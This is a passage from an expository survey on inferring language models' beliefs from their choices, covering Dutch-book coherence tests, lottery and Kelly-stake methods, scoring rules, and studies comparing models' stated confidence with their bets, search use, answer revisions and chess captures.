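Philosophers dispute how much this proves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an incoherent agent can decline to bet, and a generous bookmaker could reverse the bets and hand the agent a sure gain. Betting prices can also differ from beliefs, which is a more serious problem for anyone trying to measure beliefs. Suppose a woman must name a price for a ticket that pays $1 if 1,003 is prime, and an opponent who knows the answer then decides which of them buys. She is 60% sure that it is prime. If she names 60 cents, she loses 40 cents if she is right and 60 cents if she is wrong, or 48 cents on average by her own reckoning. If she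 names $1, she loses nothing if she is right and $1 if she is wrong, which averages only 40 cents. Her best price is $1, although her belief is 0.6. (The number is 17 × 59, so she loses the dollar.)

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied de Finetti's test to 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-OSS-120B. Using a separate session for each question, they asked each model for the probability that a stock's return on the next trading day would fall in a certain range. They then calculated the largest profit that someone betting at those probabilities could guarantee. No model placed a bet, so the test measured stated confidence.

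In one especially incoherent set of answers, the probability was 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0 (in units of the stock's recent standard deviation), 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but total only 0.7833. A bettor could buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 0.011 per unit staked.

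This profit also measures how far the answers are from coherence. In the example, the smallest adjustment that would make the three probabilities coherent is to move each by about 0.011. For GPT-OSS-120B the average was 0.002, which is too small to matter when comparing a stated probability with a hedge or a bet. For Mistral Small 3.2 it was 0.199, so at least one answer would typically have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. A bet that seemed to contradict one of Mistral's stated probabilities might fit another that it gave about the same stock. When the researchers put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence almost disappeared.

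### Bets, lotteries and stakes

Accepting a single bet gives only a bound on the probability. If a ticket that pays 1 point costs $m$ points, buying it gains $1-m$ with probability $p$ and loses $m$ otherwise, for an average of

$$p(1-m)-(1-p)m=p-m$$

An agent that cares only about its average number of points should buy when $p$ is above $m$ and refuse when $p$ is below it. A model that buys at 0.60 therefore has an implied probability of 0.60 or more, which is compatible with "likely", "very likely" and "certain". (Submitting an answer in a quiz with penalties is also a bet of this kind, and the penalty sets the price.)

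Offering the ticket at several prices narrows the range. If the model buys at 0.60 and refuses at 0.70, its implied probability lies between them. But models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may buy at 0.65 on one run and refuse on the next. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by fitting one hidden belief to the choices a model makes about the same case under different instructions. For an instruction with two possible actions, the fit gives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the threshold for acting is the probability whose log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, equal $-a/b$. If $a=-0.81$ and $b=2$, for instance, the log-odds are 0.405 and the threshold is 0.60. The researchers found that this simple scheme described the models' choices well. Still, a model that buys often could have either a strong belief or a low threshold, and telling which requires further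 information or an additional assumption.

A comparison with a lottery of known odds can give a single probability instead of a range. The researcher offers the agent a choice between a prize if Fincher directed the film and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red, and varies the number of red balls until the agent has no preference. If that happens at 68 red balls, the implied probability is 0.68. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a simpler version for people, in which a person chooses between receiving a dollar if one statement is true and receiving a dollar if another is true. The choice shows which statement the person thinks is more likely, but not by how much.

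The lottery method works without knowing how much the agent values the prize. With $k$ as the share of red balls and $u$ as the utility function, the two options differ in expected utility by

$$(p-k)\,\bigl(u(\text{prize})-u(\text{nothing})\bigr)$$

As long as the agent would rather have the prize than not, its choice depends only on the sign of $p-k$. The method assumes that the agent treats the two kinds of uncertainty alike, though many people prefer a gamble with known odds. It also assumes that the order of the options doesn't affect the choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly requires a model to give equal probability to two labels for the same alternative. A model that picks "A" 60% of the time when A and B are the same lottery would seem indifferent at the wrong number of red balls. Offering each pair in both orders, and with the labels swapped,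 reduces this error.

The size of a stake also gives a point, but only if the researcher knows the agent's utility function. Suppose the agent has a wealth of 1 and spends a fraction $f$ of it on tickets that cost $m$ and pay 1. It gets $f/m$ tickets, so its wealth becomes $1+f(1-m)/m$ if it wins and $1-f$ if it loses. With logarithmic utility, its expected utility is

$$p\ln\!\left(1+\frac{f(1-m)}{m}\right)+(1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

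The best stake is where the derivative with respect to $f$ is zero:

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{m+f(1-m)}=\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Cross-multiplying and cancelling leaves $p-m=f(1-m)$, which gives the stake for a known belief and the belief for a known stake:

$$f=\frac{p-m}{1-m},\qquad p=m+f(1-m)$$

A stake of 20% at a price of 0.60 therefore implies a probability of 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.68. (If $p$ is below $m$, the agent should buy no tickets.)

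Under another utility function, the same stake implies another probability. At the best stake, the implied odds are the odds in the price multiplied by the ratio of what a little extra wealth is worth after a loss and after a win:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{m}{1-m}\cdot\frac{u'(1-f)}{u'\bigl(1+f(1-m)/m\bigr)}$$

For the 20% stake at a price of 0.60, wealth is 0.80 after a loss and 1.133 after a win, with these results:

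| Utility of wealth $w$ | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| $w$ (indifferent to risk) | 0.60 |
| $\sqrt{w}$ | 0.64 |
| $\ln w$ | 0.68 |
| $-1/w$ (the most averse to risk) | 0.75 |

On Eikema and colleagues' scale, the first three probabilities are "likely" and the last is "quite likely". If a model staked 20% and said "quite likely", its wording would match its choice under the last utility function but be too confident under the others. In the first row, the agent is indifferent to risk, so it would stake everything if its probability were above 0.60 and nothing if it were below. It would choose 20% only at exactly 0.60, where every stake has the same expected value. If the rules capped stakes at 20%, that choice would imply a probability of 0.60 or more.

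The researcher also has to know what the agent counts as its wealth. Under logarithmic utility, a stake of 20 coins out of 100 implies a probability of 0.68. If the agent also counts 900 coins it holds elsewhere, it is staking only 2% of its wealth, and the implied probability is 0.608.

Gamblers know the logarithmic stake as the Kelly criterion. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) tested it among several rules for betting on language models' forecasts. Returns under the Kelly rule varied widely and fell to −100% for many models, because the rule treats any disagreement with the market as a real advantage and bets too much when the forecast is wrong. In that study, the formula turned forecasts into stakes. Inferring a belief from a stake requires the model to choose the stake itself, roughly as the formula would.

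### Scoring rules and attitudes to risk

Another approach is to ask for a number and pay the agent by how accurate it turns out to be. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, as Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, put it, an honest report has a strictly higher expected payoff than any other report. The best-known example is the Brier score. An agent that reports $r$ receives $1-(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $1-r^2$ if it does not. If it believes in the event to degree $p$, it expects

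$$1-p(1-r)^2-(1-p)r^2$$

The derivative of the expected score with respect to $r$ is $2(p-r)$, which is zero only at $r=p$. Someone who is 70% sure expects a score of 0.79 from reporting 0.70, but 0.75 from reporting 0.90. A report that is off by $d$ lowers the expected score by $d^2$. An error of 5 percentage points lowers it by only 0.0025, so an agent with any other reason to misreport its probability slightly may do so.

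The proof assumes an agent that is indifferent to risk. An agent with square-root utility and a belief of 0.70 does best by reporting about 0.65, because a report closer to 0.5 makes the two possible payments more equal. Attitudes to risk also distort simple bets. An agent with logarithmic utility and a belief of 0.65 should buy a few tickets at 0.60, but should refuse if its only option is to spend half its wealth on them.

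Paying in lottery tickets avoids this problem. Instead of 0.91 of a dollar, the agent receives a 91% chance of winning a fixed prize. Any agent that wants the prize and maximises expected utility will then maximise its chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk. Chen and colleagues use tickets similarly among several bettors, with the winner taking all the money wagered, although they mainly aimed to solve other problems in designing betting schemes.

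Scoring in different units does not remove the effects of wording. Adding 10 to every score in the *Fight Club* quiz would give 11 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 10 for a withheld one. For an agent that maximizes its expected score, the threshold would still be about 91%. But people often treat a loss differently from a missed gain, and a model trained on their writing might do the same. If a model submitted its answer under the original scores and withheld it under the new ones, only a belief of almost exactly 91% would fit both choices.

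Mentioning stakes can affect a model's stated confidence as well as its choices. Andrews and Sarkar added a note to some of GPT-OSS-120B's prompts saying that the user had about 10% of their savings invested in the company. The note made the model's forecasts less coherent, as did a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. If the same wording affects both the bet and the stated probability, the two could agree for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence in the answer.

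### Whether incentives work on a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that bets and scoring rules do not work on language models. A researcher can promise a model money for winning a bet, or a payment based on its Brier score, but the model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. They also doubt that models have preferences, and they consider a model's behaviour weak evidence of its beliefs because it makes no long-term plans and affects the world almost entirely through text. They recommend looking for beliefs inside the model instead, for example with probes, which are separate models that use the language model's internal activations to estimate whether it treats a sentence as true.

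The objection that models show too little behaviour to infer probabilities from is weaker than it was in 2024, because agents now carry out long tasks with tools and make many choices along the way. The objection about payment still holds, because a model can spend a budget without valuing what is left. Without an assumption about what the model values, the same 20% stake could imply a probability of 0.60 or 0.75.

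Real payment may not be necessary to infer a probability from a choice. People often answer hypothetical questions about bets sensibly, and the inference only requires that the stated payoffs govern the model's choice, for whatever reason. A model trained to follow instructions might choose as if it wanted points just because it was instructed to. The implied probability would then describe the model under those instructions, and might not apply in a conversation where nobody mentions points.

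One reply to Herrmann and Levinstein is therefore to state the utility function in the prompt. Wang and colleagues' quiz does this by listing the points for each outcome. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study with a currency called LLMCoin, told models to maximise their coins and showed them a running score. Even though the coins were fictional, bet size indicated accuracy. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and very small bets were much less reliable.

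This does not give the probability behind any one stake, because we don't know how the model chooses its stakes. "Maximise your coins" could mean maximising the expected number of coins, in which case a bettor facing fixed odds should stake either everything or nothing. It could also mean maximising the bankroll's growth rate over many bets, for which the logarithmic formula is right. Or the model could have learned only that people bet more when they feel sure. A researcher could use past bets to calculate how often stakes of a given size win, but that would measure the model's accuracy rather than the probability it acts on.

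Changing the payoffs is a more direct check. If the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 1 to 100 points and a model with moderate confidence submits just as often, its choices are not based on the points. The results are harder to interpret when a model responds to the penalty, but not as its stated confidence would suggest. In Wang and colleagues' quiz, GPT-5-nano's decisions fitted its stated probabilities little better than chance. It may have acted on a different probability from the one it stated, or its choices may have reflected a goal other than points. A single decision is not enough to tell which.

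The other reply is to use tests that do not need a known utility function, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) does. Researchers can also test whether a model has stable preferences instead of assuming it does. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* sets out conditions for this and stresses that the models' design does not guarantee they are met. One condition, besides the requirement about labels, is that a model offered options A and B puts all its probability on those two answers. A model that often commented on gambling instead of choosing would fail, and the choices it did make might be a poor guide to what it would do if it had to bet.

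### The 2024 study of "revealed belief"

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) compared a model's stated answer about a probability with how it completes a text about the same event. For the stated answer, they gave the model a multiple-choice question, such as the probability that a fair die falls on face 2. For the completion, they gave it a text saying that a die has six equally likely faces and ending with "the die lands on face", then recorded the probability of each number as the next token. They call this second measure the model's "revealed belief", a term that suggests a belief inferred from choices, but neither measure involves a bet or a hedge.

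The models were open-weight models from the Llama 3, Yi 1.5, Gemma, Qwen2 and Mistral families, chosen as the best available in May 2024. The larger ones nearly always stated the right answer when all the outcomes were equally likely, but their completions were uneven. The completions usually favoured the first possibility, such as face 1 of a die or option "A" in a list, and this bias was stronger for lettered options. Llama-3-70B's completions strongly favoured "Left" over "Right", which the order of the two words could not explain. An earlier roll affected the completions even when the models were told that it did not affect the next one. Training the models to follow instructions did not improve the completions.

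The researchers conclude that models handled partial information about a result better in completions than in stated answers. When the prompt said that a roll was even, for example, they found that the models' completions gave odd numbers a probability close to zero. Stated answers were often wrong in such cases. When the prompt said that the roll was even and greater than 2, the probability of a wrong stated answer was at least 0.95 in ten of the eleven sets of results that the researchers print. But the two scores are on different scales, because the researchers scored stated answers by the probability of choosing a wrong option, and completions by the largest gap between the model's probability for an outcome and the true one. For rolls that were even and greater than 2, that gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.40, so some models' completions were also quite inaccurate.

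These models are long out of date, and a current model might complete the sentences quite differently. The more lasting problem is that a model has nothing at stake when it completes a sentence. Someone writing a story about a roll of a fair die has to pick a number, and may write "three" without thinking it more likely than the others. A model trained to continue such stories should learn which numbers writers tend to pick. Its completion probabilities could then be far from one in six, even if it would accept a bet on any face at the correct price.

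Even with a prize for naming the right face, the frequency of each answer would not equal the probability the model assigns to it. All faces of a fair die are equally good guesses, so a model that always answered "one" would win as often as with any other strategy. If a coin lands heads two times in three, the best guess is heads every time, so a model that assigned the correct probabilities and maximized its expected prize would answer "heads" 100% of the time. Those answers would imply only that it assigned heads a probability of at least one half, because heads is at least as good a guess as tails anywhere in that range.

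## Bets, tool calls and challenged answers

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared models' confidence with how they bet on future events, whether they searched for an answer instead of giving one, and whether they kept an answer that a user disputed. They first published the study in November 2025 as *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* and later retitled it *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven models, all since surpassed by newer ones: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured confidence using stated confidence, token confidence and sampling consistency, though not every experiment used all three. They did not study unprompted hedges.

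### Bets on future events

A model can bet in line with its beliefs only if it can turn a probability into a bet, so the researchers first checked this with a coin toss. The model has $100, and a market puts the chance that a fair coin lands heads at 25%. The prompt tells the model to form its own estimate and then bet as a trader with logarithmic utility would. By the stake formula for that utility function, the best bet is (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75, or a third of the money, on heads. Most of the models could bet correctly in artificial cases like this one. (The prompt contains two worked examples, one of them wrong. It tells a trader who puts heads at 15% to bet $13.3 on tails, when the formula gives $40. The mistake should do little harm here, because the right bet is on heads.)

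The main experiment used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which opened after the models' training data ended. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Pal and colleagues first measured the model's probability for each event, as a stated number and as token confidence. In a separate prompt, they presented a market probability (45.4% for the revenue question) as the price of a bet and asked the model how much of $100 to stake and on which side. They ran this with logarithmic utility and then with linear utility, where the best bet is the full $100 on whichever side looks underpriced.

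A model's bet matches its probability if the model picks Yes when that probability is above the price and No when it is below. No model's bets matched more than 79% of the time, whichever utility function and measure of confidence the researchers used. The GPT models often bet against their own probabilities, in many cases more than half the time. Most models also sized their bets poorly. Under logarithmic utility, their bets were further from the optimal ones, on average, than placing no bets would have been.

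Still, a model usually chose the same side under both utility functions, with a correlation of about 90% between the choices. Something stable therefore determined the bets, but it was often not the probability that the researchers had measured beforehand.

People don't always act on their stated beliefs either. In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had people play a two-option game repeatedly for money and asked them how likely they thought each of their opponent's moves was. The players chose the best option given their stated belief about three quarters of the time. In *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games*, Rey-Biel (2009) used games with three options, each played once, and players chose the best option given their stated belief about two thirds of the time. Players choosing at random would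 do so half the time in the first study and a third of the time in the second. The most consistent model's 79% is close to the human rates, while a model that bets on its own side less than half the time is well below them. The comparison is loose because the players, unlike the models, had the same information when they stated their beliefs as when they chose their moves.

### Whether the price changed the model's estimate

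The models saw the market price only in the betting prompt, which also told them to form an estimate before betting. The price reflects other people's forecasts, which are evidence, so a sensible forecaster may well revise its estimate after seeing it. A bet that contradicts the earlier probability could then be consistent with the revised one.

Suppose a model gave the revenue question 60% before it saw the price of 45.4%. Its best bet under logarithmic utility depends on where its estimate ends up:

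| Estimate when betting | Best bet |
|---|---|
| 60% (no change) | $26.7 on Yes |
| 52.7% (halfway to the price) | $13.4 on Yes |
| 45.4% (adopts the price) | nothing |
| 40% (goes past the price) | $11.9 on No |

In general, let $p$ be the first estimate, $m$ the price and $w$ the weight the model still gives to its first estimate, so that its new estimate is $wp+(1-w)m$. If $p$ is above $m$, the best stake is now

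$$\frac{wp+(1-w)m-m}{1-m}=w\cdot\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

which is the old stake multiplied by $w$. Moving towards the price makes the bet smaller and, in the limit, removes the reason to bet. It never changes the side. Under linear utility it doesn't even make the bet smaller, since the best bet stays at $100 until the estimate reaches the price.

The sizes of the bets also count against this explanation. A bet that is on the right side but too small is still closer to the best bet than no bet is. If the models had only been moving part of the way to the price, they would have done better than by never betting, but under logarithmic utility most of them did worse. Many of their bets must therefore have been on the wrong side or more than twice the right size.

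A model that bets against its earlier belief must have moved its estimate past the price or have some other reason for the bet, and the betting prompt offers several. The prompt requires a bet, so a model that has adopted the price as its estimate must still pick a side. If it picked at random, it would bet against its earlier belief about half the time, but its choices under the two utility functions would rarely agree as well as they did. A fixed habit would explain that agreement better. The only worked example in the printed betting prompt is a bet on Yes, and a model that tended to copy it would bet on Yes under both utility functions, including on questions where it had earlier given a probability below the price.

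Small differences matter too. If a model gives a probability of 47% on one occasion and 44% on the next, its estimate has hardly changed, but at a price of 45.4% the two estimates imply opposite bets. Counting only which side of the price each estimate falls on treats this the same as a move from 90% to 10%.

The models may also be bad at using new evidence. In the first version of the study, Pal and colleagues gave them some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and took the token confidence that the patient had diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements and took it again. The second figure should follow from the first by Bayes' rule, given how likely the model considers the new measurements in patients with and without diabetes. The mean squared difference from the Bayesian answer was 0.06 for Llama, which corresponds to an error of about 24 percentage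 points, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. For every model but GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite the extra measurements. A model that handles evidence this badly could be shown a price below its own estimate and lower its estimate to below that price. Its bet would then be consistent with what it believed at the time, even though the estimate was poor.

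The experiment shows that the probability a model states in one prompt poorly predicts its bet in another, which is a problem for a developer who planned to rely on it. It is much less clear whether the models bet against the beliefs they held when betting. To find out, researchers could ask the model for a new estimate after it sees the price and compare the bet with that estimate. They could also negate each question, which would expose a habit of betting on Yes.

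### Searching and standing by an answer

Unlike the price of a bet, the offer of a search tool gives the model no evidence about whether its answer is right. Pal and colleagues measured the model's confidence in its answers to 400 trivia questions, such as which sport besides football Jim Brown excelled at while at Syracuse University. They then asked each question again and offered a search tool. In the prompt, they described the tool as reliably correct and told the model to use it only if unsure.

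"Unsure" has no set threshold, so a decision to answer without searching does not imply a particular probability. The researchers therefore scored only whether searching became more common as confidence fell. They sorted the questions by confidence into ten groups of equal size, calculated how often the model answered without searching in each group, and took Spearman's rank correlation between that rate and the group's confidence. A score of 1 means that the rate rose with each step up in confidence, and −1 means that it fell with each step.

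This score doesn't penalise models for using different thresholds for what counts as unsure, but it ignores how much a model's behaviour changes. A model can score 1 if it searches on every question in the least confident group and on none in the most confident, but also if its search rate only drops from 50% to 41% in steps of one point, which a user would barely notice. With only ten groups, chance alone can produce fairly high scores, so a single score has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level.

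The model sometimes doesn't search even when it has almost no confidence in its answer. This is harder to excuse than a badly sized bet, because its instructions were to search if unsure and searching carried no penalty. In some of these cases, the measurement may have understated the model's confidence.

In the third experiment, a user disputes the model's answer with a line such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". The researchers recorded whether the model kept its answer, using five wordings of the challenge and questions on code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. Giving way is not in itself a sign of inconsistency, because an objection is evidence. Suppose that a user disputes 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, a model that was 80% sure should now be 57% sure, and one that was 60% sure should be 33% sure. A consistent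 model would keep the first answer more readily than the second, and this is what the rank correlation measures. The averages over the four datasets were:

| Model | Score with token confidence | Score with sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | not measured |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | not measured |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | not measured |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | not measured |
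| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The GPT models, which often bet against their own probabilities, are the most consistent here. So action consistency does not seem to be a general trait of a model, unless the betting results come mainly from the prompt.

Llama's scores depend almost entirely on how the researchers measured its confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored −0.89 with token confidence, meaning it tended to give up the answers it was surest of and keep the ones it doubted. With sampling consistency it scored 0.64, meaning it tended to keep the answers it was surest of. Both scores are based on the same responses to challenges, so at least one of the two measures must be a poor guide to whatever made Llama keep an answer.

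All three open models kept right answers more often than wrong ones, so their choices carried some information about accuracy. Llama kept 43% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and Gemma kept 69% and 49%. Llama gave up most of its right answers merely because it was told they were wrong. A rank correlation doesn't penalise this, because it depends on which answers a model gives up, not how many.

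Telling the models to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the rest raised Llama's average score with sampling consistency from 0.59 to 0.75. Across three such prompts and the three open models, the average score changed by between −0.03 and 0.25 with sampling consistency, and by between −0.12 and 0.24 with token confidence. The researchers also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it runs, using patterns that distinguish keeping an answer from changing it. Steering raised Mistral's score on the science questions from −0.47 to 0.46 and Llama's from 0.22 to 0.56. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent something like confidence-guided revision internally. The scores could also have risen because steering changed how readily the models gave way in general, which would change the order of ten noisy rates.

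### Calibration as a guide to choices

Calibration was a weak guide to whether a model acted on its confidence, which matters to a developer who cannot test every choice. When Pal and colleagues ranked the seven models by calibration and by action consistency, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.17. The average correlation between action consistency and task performance, such as accuracy on the questions, was 0.51. In the first version's betting results with token confidence, the worse-calibrated models tended to bet closer to their own probabilities.

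These figures come from only seven models, and a rank correlation among seven must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging several correlations helps less than it would if each came from different models. The data cannot show that accuracy is a better guide than calibration, or even that calibration is no guide at all, but they do rule out a close link in these models.

### Stake size as a signal of confidence

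Larger bets were more often right in the fictional prediction market of *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*. Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking bet on whether six other models had correctly answered each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. Each run had four rounds of 150 bets at even odds. Each bet could be from 1 to 100,000 coins, and the total bet in a round could not exceed the bettor's bankroll, which began at 1 million coins.

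| Stake in coins | Bets | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Some of this pattern would appear even if stakes did not depend on confidence in a particular bet. In the first round, bettors had 1 million coins for 150 bets, or at most 6,667 per bet on average. By the last round, the average bankroll had grown to 4.3 million, enough for about 28,700 per bet. Accuracy also rose, from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last, because the bettors learned from each round's results which models were weak. Large stakes were therefore more common in later rounds, when bets were also more accurate. Comparing bets within a single round would remove this effect.

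The study also collected no stated probabilities, so it cannot show whether a bettor that staked 50,000 coins would also have said it was nearly certain. Stake size may still be a useful signal in practice, because a plain yes or no doesn't indicate how confident the bettor is.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports the stakes and stated confidence of four models that bet on the tournament's 104 matches. The correlation between stake and confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for ChatGPT and −0.20 for Claude, which tended to stake more when it stated less confidence.

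Claude's words and choices may match despite its negative figure, because the best stake depends on how far the bettor's probability is above the price, not on the probability alone. Under logarithmic utility, the best stake is a quarter of the bankroll on a team that a model gives a 40% chance at a price of 0.20, but about 9% on a team it gives an 80% chance at a price of 0.78. Claude placed its larger stakes on long shots that it considered underpriced, which is the right policy for a bettor who trusts its own forecasts. Those forecasts were evidently poor, since Claude bet against the market 58% of the time and was the only one of the four to lose money overall. The study calls Grok's betting Kelly-like. Grok's bets tracked its confidence closely but had a correlation of only 0.13 with its claimed advantage over the market, which is what the Kelly formula uses.

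### High confidence in hidden-information chess

Poor calibration and a mismatch between words and choices are easy to confuse when a model acts on a belief that turns out to be wrong. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, measured both in a chess variant where a player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent. The king is the Regent at first, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly give the role to another piece. On every turn, the model gave its move and its probabilities for where the opponent's Regent was in a single response. It learned nothing between stating its belief and acting, so this test avoids the problem with the Metaculus bets.

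The main results are for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% probability of being the Regent, and one of them was. The results were similar in two separate batches of games, with 0 of 22 captures correct in one and 1 of 40 in the other.

This is a failure of calibration. A player who thinks a piece is probably the Regent should capture it, because that would win the game. The model's 62 captures followed from its stated confidence, which was wrong. Its Brier error (one minus the Brier score, so lower is better) was 0.1445 on captures, about seven times the 0.0203 it would have scored by giving every opposing piece the same probability.

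Finding the Regent may have been close to impossible. The opponent was a simple program that moved the role at nearly random times, and no method that Joshi tried reliably beat equal probabilities once the rules no longer determined which piece was the Regent. Failing to find it is therefore not a fault in the model. But a calibrated player would have spread its probabilities across many pieces, and the model repeatedly put more than half on a single piece.

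Joshi argues that general overconfidence cannot fully explain the excess error, because about 99% of it came from the high-confidence captures. But squared errors concentrate at high confidence anyway. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.80 has a squared error of 0.64 and a forecast of 0.10 has one of 0.01, so an overconfident model would show much the same pattern in any task. Flash-Lite was also the worst calibrated of 15 models in a separate benchmark that Joshi cites.

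Other models were right more often, but they had fewer captures. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 (and in 4 of 10 with more room to reason), and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. Only the difference between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically clear.

For 91 of Flash-Lite's captures, Joshi checked whether the model had listed the captured piece among its candidates for the Regent. It had in 24 (26.4%), no more than the 29.2% expected by chance, so the model's captures seem to have had little to do with its stated beliefs about the Regent. The exact count is doubtful because the paper describes all 91 as captures on turns when the model named at least two candidates, but then says it named only one in 17 of the 24.

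A model can also ignore those beliefs without being inconsistent, because taking an undefended queen is good chess even if the queen is certainly not the Regent. In one game the model gave two squares a 70% and a 20% chance of holding the Regent, captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be the Regent. Its move contradicted its stated belief only if it could have captured the piece on the 70% square that turn, since a 70% chance of winning immediately is worth more than almost any other capture. Counting the turns on which a model passes up such a capture would measure action consistency much more directly.

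### Training against incoherence

A bet can match a model's confidence only if the model has a definite confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence in related answers could come from a single set of probabilities. The main tests, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and compared its stated confidence, token confidence and consistency across 16 sampled answers.

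One test adds up the confidence a model gives to different answers to the same question. The total should be 1, because only one answer can be right. On average, the total was off by 5.06 for stated confidence and by 4.13 for token confidence. A model that gives six different answers on different runs, and reports near-certainty in each, has a total of about 6. Sampling consistency passes the test automatically, since the shares of the 16 answers must add up to 1.

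The other tests use questions with two steps, such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" If a model is 80% sure that Fincher directed the film and 90% sure of Fincher's birthplace, it should be 72% sure of the whole answer, the product of the two. With sampling consistency, confidence in the whole answer differed from this product by 0.257 on average. Once told that the director is Fincher, the model should also be at least as sure of his birthplace as it was of the answer to the whole question. It was less sure in 31% of cases. Confidence scores that were near 100% for every question broke this rule in just 4.9% of cases, but only because equal scores don't break it.

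The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. With 16 answers per question, one or two stray answers can make the easier question look harder. A coherent model can also break the rule if it would have got the first step wrong. Suppose a model is 95% sure that Sofia Coppola directed *Fight Club* and certain that she was born in New York. It gives "New York" at least 95%. If it is then told that the director was Fincher, whose birthplace it hardly knows, it might give "Denver" 60%. Its confidence drops because the correction removed a false belief, which is consistent with the rules of probability.

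Matta and colleagues also report that step-by-step reasoning and training on human feedback, two common ways of improving calibration, made confidence a better guide to accuracy but left its incoherence unchanged.

*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by the same researchers, presents the tests as CoherenceBench and adds a training method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation. Based on the Dutch book argument, the method penalizes a model when its probabilities would let a bookmaker guarantee a profit. The penalty covers four types of logical relation between questions. It can be calculated without knowing which answers are true, because the bookmaker would profit whatever the answers were.

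Matta and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on the Brier score. They report that their method produced more coherent confidence, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others. Their abstract does not mention better calibration or any effect on the model's choices, and coherence guarantees neither. If a model gives 50% to every statement and 50% to its negation, the bookmaker cannot profit from those pairs, even if many of the statements are obviously true. The bookmaker in training uses only the probabilities the model reports, so a model could learn to report perfectly coherent probabilities and still bet against them.

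## Answering or abstaining when errors are penalised

Suppose a quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, takes off $\lambda$ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

$$p-(1-p)\lambda=p(1+\lambda)-\lambda$$

by answering. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

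For the 10-point penalty in the *Fight Club* quiz, the break-even probability is 10/11, or about 0.91, so a model whose stated probability of 0.70 is accurate would lose points on average by answering.

Asking the same question at several penalties reveals more than a single decision does. As the penalty rises, a model that maximises its expected score will keep answering until the threshold for answering exceeds its probability of being correct, and then abstain.

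| Penalty for a wrong answer | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for answering | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

If it answers at a penalty of 3 and abstains at 10, its implied probability is between 0.75 and 0.91.

A model that still answers when the penalty is 100 points either gives its answer a more than 99% chance of being right or isn't trying to maximise points. One question isn't enough to tell which, but a large set of hard questions can help, because a model that maximises points and has a normal spread of confidence would abstain on a few more questions each time the penalty rose. If the share it abstains on never changes, even if that share is large, the penalty is probably not affecting its choices. A model that abstained on the same third of the questions at every penalty from 0.1 to 100 could be maximising points only if it gave every answer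 either a less than 9% or a more than 99% chance of being right.

### What RiskEval found

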